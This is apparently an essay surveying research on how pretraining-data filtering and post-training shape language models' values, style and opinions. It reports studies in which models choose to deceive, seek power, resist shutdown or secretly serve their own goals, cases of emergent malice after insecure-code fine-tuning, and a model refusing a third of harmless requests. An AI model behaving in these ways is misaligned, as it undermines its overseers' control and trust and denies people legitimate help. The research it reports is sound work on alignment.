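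Style affects these scores even when the information stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while preserving their content. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Some of the rewritten pages may have been clearer and better for teaching, so not every increase is an error. But human graders gave marks 0.77 points lower, on average, than a Llama model following the same instructions, though that comparison used only 100 pages, chosen because rewriting had changed their scores the most.

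This is some of the clearest evidence that a widely used filter favours calm, encyclopaedic prose. It is harder to say whose preference this is, because people wrote the instructions, Llama applied them to grade text, and a second program learned to approximate Llama's grades. Each step could have introduced a bias towards Wikipedia's style that Hugging Face's staff did not intend.

The filter also seems to have made informal dialect much rarer. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in about 0.03% of FineWeb documents and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a roughly thirtyfold difference. When they tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on another web collection, 13 were more likely to remove text in this dialect than text in the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference text, so filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia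 does not always produce this bias. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the loss of minority dialects partly to language detectors that are unreliable on them.

The filter for DCLM, another widely used web collection, learned from different examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) identifies them as OpenHermes, a set of instructions with answers, and posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports using both sources again, along with textbook-style material. Reddit's users therefore still help to define good web text, but the examples are now helpful answers to questions, whereas in 2019 they were any linked pages that people liked. Favoring text like these answers might make a model sound more like an assistant before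 anyone trains it to be one, although these studies did not test that.

A classifier of this kind does not simply find pages that resemble its examples. If it learns perfectly from equal amounts of reference text and web text, Nait Saada and colleagues show, the score it gives a page is

score = *p*(reference) ÷ [*p*(reference) + *p*(web)],

where *p*(reference) is the probability of finding such a page among the reference texts and *p*(web) is the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. A page nine times as probable among the reference texts as on the web scores 0.9, even if it is rare in both. A page that is common among the reference texts but equally common on the web scores only 0.5. High-scoring pages are therefore unlike the ordinary web as well as like the examples.

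When the team trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections, the strictest ones, surprisingly, often made a model worse at predicting the reference texts as a whole. With two of the reference sets, the model became worse than one trained on unfiltered text. The filter had matched only the part of the reference set that looked least like the web. A developer who picks reference texts they admire may therefore get a corpus that reflects only some of what they admired.

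Other methods combine several scores. Meta-rater, which Zhuang and colleagues proposed in 2025, grades pages for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and learns how to weight the grades. People still define each quality, but they don't directly decide how much it counts.

Developers copy each other's filters as well as their collections. Ettinger and colleagues write that the first filtering steps for Olmo 3 essentially follow DCLM's, and that they took their lists of words banned in web addresses from two other collections.

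Some developers' statements about filtering are direct evidence of their own values. *Dolma* (2024) concedes that language-model filters, including those used for the Dolma corpus, select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports that pro-Russian, anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda remained in the Russian text after filtering, and calls this content problematic.

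### What better test scores justify

Developers can defend filtering on the grounds that it works. In the ByteDance comparison, models trained on pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu filter clearly outscored those trained on randomly selected pages. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as they kept a smaller and higher-scoring share of the web. A developer who can train on only part of the web and wants a model that answers such questions well therefore has a good reason to filter.

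A higher test score after filtering does not show that the discarded writing was bad. Nait Saada and colleagues got their best results on ARC-Easy by using ARC-Easy's own questions as the reference set, so at least part of the gain comes from choosing text that resembles the test. Standard tests are also unlikely to contain African American Language, as Deas and colleagues point out, so a filter could remove every example of it without lowering a model's score.

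Higher test scores can also hide worse performance elsewhere. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on data that pairs images with text, cites earlier research in which keeping only English-language pairs improved results on Western-centred tests but worsened the models' understanding of other cultures and their performance for poorer groups. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes recovering useful training text from pages that standard filters rate poorly, and cites a separate finding that those filters have implicit cultural biases.

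The scores also do not justify filtering as strictly as possible. Gao trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, selected with GPT-3's rule at different values of α. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell, and the strictest setting was best on almost none of the tests. The share of text resembling books held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then fell sharply, because the classifier had learned to recognise popular web pages, which book-like prose did not resemble. Gao's strictest filter discarded 93% of documents, a smaller share than OpenAI had discarded for GPT-3.

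The case for filtering may also weaken as developers use more computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens and compared training on all of it with training on what five filters, including DCLM's full procedure, kept. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample when trained long enough, with many repetitions of the data. The larger models did better on unfiltered text even when the measure was how well they predicted FineWeb-Edu's educational pages.

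These experiments were small, and the strictest filter left only 2% of the sample, so its models had to train on a tiny amount of text many times. Mohri and colleagues measured prediction and test performance, which do not show whether the models trained on unfiltered text expressed different opinions or were ruder. They estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection could begin to beat training on a filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some three million times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Developers with less computing power would still gain from filtering, so they would still have to choose a filter.

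## Does changing the pretraining data change a model's behaviour?

A few groups have trained models from scratch on different text and compared the choices the models make, to test whether the text changes how a model behaves and not only what it knows. In the most thorough of these experiments, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

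The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that lie, scheme or turn on people, both in fiction and in technical papers on AI safety. If a prompt describes a base model trained on such text as an AI assistant, the model may predict that the assistant will behave like those systems. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They include deceiving people, seeking power and resisting shutdown among misaligned behaviours.

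### Four sets of training text

Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens: 500 billion of web text from the DCLM collection, then 50 billion of midtraining. The four versions were as follows:

- The unfiltered model used the text as it stood, including whatever it contained about AI.
- For the filtered model, the team removed documents that mentioned AI companies, technical terms such as "large language models" or fictional villains such as HAL 9000. They also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". About 9% of the pretraining text went, and repeats of other documents took its place.
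- The third model used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems take a misaligned action.
- The fourth used the unfiltered text plus a similar amount in which AI systems take the aligned action.

To compare the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. Small models often favour whichever answer comes first, so the team put every question in eight formats, half of them with the answers reversed.

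The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 of these questions. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents on each side, ranging from news articles to film plots. Each document described an AI system in a similar situation and explained why it rejected the alternative. The team left the remaining 1,503 questions without documents to test whether an effect carried over to other situations.

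All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference optimisation on more than 250,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The post-trained models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless when they answered.

| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Assistant, matched questions | Assistant, held-out questions |
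|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect. It worked almost as well on questions with no matching documents, and post-training did not erase the effect. Removing text about AI helped less. Misaligned examples made the base model slightly worse on the matched questions and no worse on the others, perhaps because ordinary web text already contained many descriptions of badly behaved AI systems.

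The model that had trained on misaligned examples became a better assistant than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They have no explanation for why this model's misaligned choices had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while it was still receiving the same share of misaligned documents.

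### When the text comes

The team also trained models that received the synthetic documents only late. One set got them only in midtraining. Another got them in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were synthetic. Both used about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth of what the main models received. For aligned examples, the shares of misaligned choices on the matched questions were:

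| Aligned examples added | Base model | Assistant, no instruction | Assistant told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| In midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| In the last billion tokens only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit. This is true of the base models and of the assistants given the instruction, where midtraining produced about four fifths of the improvement. Without the instruction, it produced only about half. More strikingly, text amounting to less than a thousandth of the training data (last row) did nearly as much as ten times that amount spread throughout training.

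Timing mattered even more for the misaligned examples. Models that received them only in midtraining or only at the end became assistants that made misaligned choices 42% and 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Yet the same kind of document improved the finished assistant when it was included throughout training. Someone who added text to promote a view could therefore end up with an assistant less inclined to that view, and might not find out without testing the finished assistant.

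### How far the result reaches

Every figure above comes from a forced choice between two written options. The models never had to carry out a plan, use a tool or decide unprompted that a situation called for honesty. *Alignment Pretraining* describes the scores as measures of propensity, and its models were too weak for more realistic tests. A model might also learn which answer an AI system is supposed to give without becoming less likely to deceive someone in a long conversation.

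The held-out questions partly address the worry that the documents only taught the model to pass the test. They came from different sources than the other questions, and the aligned model still chose badly only 6% of the time. But one model wrote both sets, in the same format and about the same kinds of danger, so the two tests are fairly similar. On a broader personality questionnaire, the models' scores for the "Big Five" traits, which include openness and agreeableness, hardly differed. The aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences in these traits. Text about how AI systems behave in emergencies seems to have changed the model's answers to questions about emergencies and left the rest of its character much the same.

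The aligned model was no better protected than the others against harmful fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the four assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all of them began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. But extra training on programming and multiple-choice questions left the differences between the models largely intact.

The experiment used one model size and one run per condition because each run cost roughly $35,000. The published margins of error therefore reflect only variation in the wording of the prompts, and nobody knows how much two runs on the same data would differ. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%, but it could more plausibly explain the rise from 45% to 51% or the strange recovery of the misaligned model.

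The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline. OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained without any of these synthetic documents and made misaligned choices on the matched questions only 8% of the time under the same instruction. Its developers used different data and post-training, so the comparison can't isolate a cause, but it shows that developers can reach a low score in other ways.

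The intervention's deliberateness is its main drawback as evidence of whether a curator's taste reaches a model. The team generated about 7.5 million documents that showed AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of training, more than twenty times Wikipedia's share in Olmo 3. An engineer who merely prefers well-edited prose does nothing comparable. The filtered model is closer to ordinary practice, since developers often remove pages that match a word list. Its list was crude and caught, for example, a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. Removing the matching pages still lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. A developer who removed the same pages for an unrelated reason would presumably have caused the same change unintentionally.

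### Adding a set of values

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give a model a broader set of values. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, and had another model write first-person comments on web pages based on those principles. They inserted the comments, which averaged 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents. A classifier had marked half of these documents as harmful. The comments added only about 0.5% to the training text.

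The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some received the comments from the beginning, one received them only in midtraining, and two received none. One of those two also learned nothing from the harmful documents, which has much the same effect as filtering them out. All the models then went through the same post-training, which taught them to answer users in the voice of the comments.

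The team tested the models on moral dilemmas that their training had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or keep quiet so that patients can still get the drug. The researchers used many such choices to rank sixteen values for each model. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in models that had the comments from the beginning. All the other models, including the one trained without harmful documents, favoured learning and creativity. The early comments also reduced choices of the risky option by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining.

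This is better evidence about character than a test on AI emergencies alone, because it shows a change in what a model prioritises. But it has some of the same weaknesses. The model again had to choose between fixed options, and the researchers read its answers from the probabilities it gave each one, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training that matched the comments.

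The two studies had different results on timing. In Minder's experiment, comments added only in midtraining helped the model resist attempts to extract harmful answers, but did not change its values or improve its choices in the dilemmas. The training material may explain the difference. Tice's documents described AI systems in situations very like the test questions, which a model could perhaps learn quickly, even late in training. Minder's comments were about ordinary web pages, and the model had to infer a general outlook from them. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of text on the same models.

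The effect may also depend on scale. At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the early comments improved choices in the dilemmas by only about 2 points, compared with 18 in the larger models. If the effect keeps growing with scale, small experiments understate how much pretraining text affects a model's values, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Other researchers have built preferences into pretraining by labelling or rewriting the text. Minder and colleagues cite 2023 work by Korbak and others, who conditioned pretraining on human preferences. They also cite SafeLM, a more recent model whose makers filtered web pages, rewrote unsafe ones as safer narratives and added material on moral education. In Minder's tests, SafeLM was hard to trick into harmful answers, but it also refused 33% of harmless requests. That figure fell to 17% when Minder's team applied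 their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, so much of the excessive caution evidently came from SafeLM's original post-training rather than the pretraining text.

### Text from a single period

A more drastic way to change a corpus is to leave out everything written after a certain date. Several groups have done this, mostly to study history or to test whether a model can predict later discoveries. Their models should show what happens when the whole outlook of the training text changes at once.

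*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained only on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote like a demographer and invented contradictory statistics. Given a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that didn't mention ethnicity. These are single samples from very small models, and the first prompt strongly invited prejudice. They show that the models could produce such writing, but not that they would do so without such a prompt.

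The largest such model with a published description is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) also describes a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on recent web pages, so the two models differ in their pretraining text and little else. The published comparison covers only language, numeracy, knowledge and programming. Levine and colleagues ask how the web has shaped the dispositions of today's models, and putting the same moral questions to both twins would be a good way to begin answering that.

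In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing talkie's values, though they were studying people. They asked 240 British and American adults to predict how a model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. Half predicted talkie's judgements and half predicted those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Before and after the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

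Talkie's answers evidently gave people a lower opinion of the past, which suggests that the answers expressed values many people now reject. But participants knew which kind of model they had, and the researchers screened the answers for clarity and coherence before using them. Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, ability and post-training. Yakura and colleagues say that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off date.

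Post-training also makes the effect of pretraining data harder to isolate. Levine's team at first avoided modern conversations and used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides to teach talkie to answer questions. They then used Claude to judge its answers, and concede that this shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways. After that training, an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles.

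*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that historical models reflect surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have skewed, rather than simply the opinions of their time. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, drew almost 98% of their corpus from books in Harvard's library collections. Generations of authors, publishers and librarians had already decided what that model could learn from, much as Reddit's users did for GPT-2.

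### Genre, style and philosophy

None of these studies varied only literary taste, but a few changed the genre of the training text. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. Each copy learned from 2 billion words. The first used only Wikipedia text, and for the second they replaced a quarter of that text with novels, many of them romance and fantasy.

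The novels changed the model's writing style. The Wikipedia-only model generated sentences about elections, nesting birds and chart positions. About half the sentences from the model trained with novels contained dialogue, and another quarter narrated what characters thought or did. That model was also better at predicting words such as "you", "she" and "want", even in Wikipedia articles. So a moderate change in genre can change a base model's style. Roland and So did not test whether it also changed any opinion. BERT is also a small model of an old type, and it had not been trained as an assistant.

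Novels can look like poor training data by developers' usual measures. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that extra training on fiction lowered a Norwegian model's average test score by 1.4%, while non-fiction books and newspapers together raised it by 6.5%. The fiction also made the model's writing more varied. A developer who went by the average score would leave the novels out and lose some of that variety without considering whether it was worth keeping.

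Tice and colleagues also tested fiction, rewriting out-of-copyright stories to include a kindly AI and adding them in midtraining. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a steadfast artificial companion. These stories, and a second set about a virtuous non-human character, reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about high-stakes situations did. The researchers suspect that the stories had too much plot and scenery and too little about how the AI behaved. The stories were also less closely related to the subject of the test, so the result does not show that fiction itself has little influence.

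The most suggestive evidence about style comes from a side experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. When the team wrote the comments in the third person instead of the first, the small models followed the constitution hardly better than models trained without comments. The voice of a text may therefore affect whether a model adopts its values.

The style of test questions also affects how capable a model appears. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite everyday test questions in old-fashioned prose, for example changing cookies to biscuits baked at the hearth. Their 1913 model's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%. Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens report in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) that it is hard to give a model a period style after pretraining. Including examples in the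 prompt did not make a modern model's style convincing. Output from a fine-tuned model fooled an automated judge but not human readers, and they tentatively conclude that pretraining on period prose may be necessary.

None of these experiments changed how much philosophy a corpus contained, or favoured one school over another. Minder's constitution is the nearest case, but it supplied rules of conduct for an assistant, which is very different from giving a model more Hume and less Kant. The effect of style would be easier to test. Researchers could train one model on a large set of Wikipedia-style rewrites, like those Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz made, and another on the original pages. Asking both for moral advice would show whether a preference for encyclopaedic prose affects more than a model's writing style.

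## How much survives later training?

The effects of pretraining text reach users only if they survive post-training. Researchers have two accounts of what post-training does. In one, it selects and refines a character that the model already learned from the pretraining text. In the other, the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning set the assistant's opinions, and later stages change them little.

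### Choosing among characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, gives the fullest statement of the idea that post-training selects a character. They credit several earlier writers with the idea. To predict novels, speeches and forum threads well, a model has to represent the goals, beliefs and temperaments of the people in them. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training refines one of them, the assistant persona, whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves.

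Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody seems to have trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of AI systems in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think post-training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged that goal. Anthropic says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

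The persona account also explains some odd results from fine-tuning. In a 2025 experiment by Betley and others, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues suggest that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would write it. In the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning works roughly like Bayes' rule:

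probability of a character after training ∝ probability before training × probability that this character would write the example.

Here is how one example of insecure code could shift the probabilities, with invented numbers:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 50% |
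| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 25% |

The malicious character becomes 25 times as probable, although the example contains no threats. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would hardly change. In practice, researchers have found that models trained on the same code did not become broadly malicious when the training prompts explicitly requested it.

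Evidence from inside the models supports this. Wang and others (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of broad misbehaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Lu and others (2025) found an internal direction that separates assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. It already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find patterns left over from pretraining easier to interpret than patterns created by post-training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

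If the persona account is right, the pretraining text influences both middle columns of the table. It affects which characters are available and how probable each one is, and also which traits go together. Suppose most of the patient, courteous explainers in a corpus are also politically moderate and dislike sentimental novels. A developer who fine-tuned a model only to be patient and courteous might get the politics and the literary taste as well. People who chose the text for its prose could pass on opinions this way without intending to.

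*The Persona Selection Model* does not directly test that possibility, because the evidence it presents is mostly about changes to post-training. The exception is *Alignment Pretraining*, which Marks and colleagues cite as showing that more descriptions of malign AI produce a more malign assistant. But when the descriptions were spread throughout training, the experiment found that more of them produced a less malign assistant, which a simple count of good and bad role models would not predict.

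### What a character may not explain

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model prefers, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. Post-training had evidently changed how the model predicted events outside the assistant's own replies, so it had done more than select a persona.

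An assistant could also acquire a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer training a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if no character wanted to keep users engaged. That goal would come from post-training, though the characters would still come from the pretraining text.

Critics expect problems like these to grow. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* calls persona theory one of the most useful theories available, but stresses that reinforcement learning is now a main way of making models more powerful and that much of the risk may come from post-training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can fairly easily select for traits such as helpfulness, but argues that the theory doesn't fully describe current AI and won't fully describe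 future AI either. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well on a task, whether or not any character in the training text would have done it.

Marks and colleagues agree that much more post-training would probably make finished models less like their base models. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues have the intuition, which they have not measured, that the persona account did not become a weaker guide. Other research on whether post-training adds new abilities is mixed. One team found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

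### Tracking opinions through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured when a model's opinions change. They started with four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family (4 and 8 billion). They saved copies throughout post-training and asked each copy the same 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty, religion and climate change.

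Each copy wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the team averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. For each stance, the team calculated

drift = average probability at the end of a training stage − average probability at its start.

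They also recorded how much of the stage had passed before the probability came close to its highest or lowest point.

The supervised fine-tuning experiments compared two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that another OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

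These shifts resembled the stances in the datasets. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted models to follow instructions, so the models picked up stances that nobody had set out to teach.

The team then applied preference optimisation, using two popular collections of ranked answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three training methods. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and penalises the assistant for moving far from its starting point. DPO learns directly from pairs of answers, and SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage caused little or no drift. Their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform than that. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer, in percentage points:

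| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Most of these changes are modest, but SimPO increased support for climate action by more than Alpaca had increased support for immigration, so "usually smaller" describes the effect of common preference data better than "minimal" does.

Preference data can have a much larger effect if it contrasts opinions. In standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in length, tone or style, and rarely in stance. The team made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and used them to train the smaller Llama model. With DPO, marking the supportive answers as preferred made supportive answers on abortion 84 points more probable, and reversing the labels made opposing answers 90 points more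 probable. PPO barely changed the model's stance in either direction, probably because it penalizes moving away from the starting model.

This is strong evidence that post-training can set an assistant's stated opinion on a subject the training covers. But the models were small, and their post-training was much simpler than a leading developer's. Bhatia and colleagues also deliberately left open how much of a model's values comes from pretraining.

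### Drifting back toward the base model

Post-training may set opinions without setting them firmly. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return toward their pretrained behaviour when someone trains them further. Their mathematical argument treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well amount to the same thing. If a small amount of new data disturbs the model, then, up to a constant factor,

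rate at which compression of the alignment data worsens ≈ *k* × rate at which compression of the pretraining data worsens,

where *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. With a thousand times as much pretraining data, the model would lose its fit to the alignment examples roughly a thousand times faster. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to joined springs, in which the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

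The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats all the datasets as one, so it ignores the order of training. Order had large effects in *Alignment Pretraining*, which makes the exact ratio doubtful for real models.

The experiments support the general tendency. In one, the team fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy of each at three points during training. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. In all 27 comparisons, training loss was lower when the later copy learned from the earlier one. With the Alpaca data, for example, the smallest model had a loss of 0.17 when its third copy was trained on the first copy's answers, and 0.23 when the first was trained on the third's. Some of the other gaps were tiny, and the earlier answers may simply have been easier to predict.

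In another experiment, the team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first set lost the behaviour faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. But the second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the models did not revert on their own. The result matters most when someone fine-tunes a finished model again, and it doesn't mean that an assistant's opinions drift back during ordinary use.

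### Which stage governs what

The two accounts are largely compatible. *Value Drifts* tested subjects that its fine-tuning datasets discussed, and on those subjects the examples had a strong influence. No fine-tuning dataset can cover every moral dilemma, historical quarrel or novel that users ask about. On topics the dataset doesn't cover, a model has to generalise, and the persona account predicts that it will answer in the character suggested by its other training. Fine-tuning may therefore determine a model's opinions on the questions it covers, while associations from pretraining determine many of the others.

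The persona account can explain part of what Bhatia and colleagues found. Alpaca consists mostly of ordinary tasks with helpful answers. Training on it may have made a generally agreeable character more probable, and such a character may tend to support whatever a question is about. Researchers could test this by removing every example about immigration from Alpaca and fine-tuning the same base models on the rest. If support for immigration still rose, the models would have generalized to that stance from the remaining examples.

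Even if fine-tuning has a strong effect, the people who choose training data would still have influence, because a few people also choose the fine-tuning conversations, write the instructions for annotators and decide which answers to prefer. They work with far less text than a pretraining team does, so they can control its content more closely. They can also import someone else's choices. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral conversations from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions, a habit they trace to GPT-3.5. A developer who fine-tuned on WildChat would pass on part of OpenAI's earlier policy about what its assistant should decline to discuss.

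### Crossing base models with post-training

Researchers can separate the two influences by giving different base models identical post-training, and giving the same base model different kinds of post-training. With base models A and B and fine-tuning datasets X and Y, they would train four assistants and score each on some value, such as support for immigration. If AX is the score of base model A after training on X, then

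effect of base model = [(AX − BX) + (AY − BY)] ÷ 2

effect of fine-tuning = [(AX − AY) + (BX − BY)] ÷ 2.

If AX − BX differs greatly from AY − BY, the effect of the base model depends on the fine-tuning, and neither average fully describes the results.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran this experiment on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, three times each with different random settings. They measured how clearly the resulting models fell into groups, on a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means no clear grouping. Grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. The base model mattered more, but even its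 score of 0.10 is weak. The ordering was the same for Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned. These biases are errors of reasoning, and opinions may behave differently.

Two other experiments come closer to values, although both started from models that already had some post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares reward models, which score answers during preference optimisation. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom more than those built on Google's Gemma, which leaned toward love and friendship. The raw base models differed in the same way. When the researchers trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With about 100,000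 preferences or more, it largely closed, but models built on Qwen still differed from both.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied tact. They asked models what someone would say about a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets, using two training methods. The choice of dataset shifted the weights, but Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did under every combination of dataset and method.

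*Value Drifts* contains a comparison of this kind as well. The smaller Llama and Qwen models received the same WildChat fine-tuning and the same specially made preference pairs, using DPO. The table shows how far each moved toward the stance it was trained to take, in percentage points:

| Topic | Llama, trained to support | Qwen, trained to support | Llama, trained to oppose | Qwen, trained to oppose |
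|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +84 | +85 | +90 | +62 |
| Economic and social policy | +77 | +75 | +63 | +23 |
| Immigration | +53 | +56 | +46 | +16 |
| Climate action | +44 | +37 | +57 | +8 |

The two models responded almost equally to training in favour of these positions, but Llama moved much further than Qwen when trained against them. On climate action, Qwen mostly shifted from supportive to neutral answers. The same post-training therefore affected the two models differently, even on subjects it covered directly.

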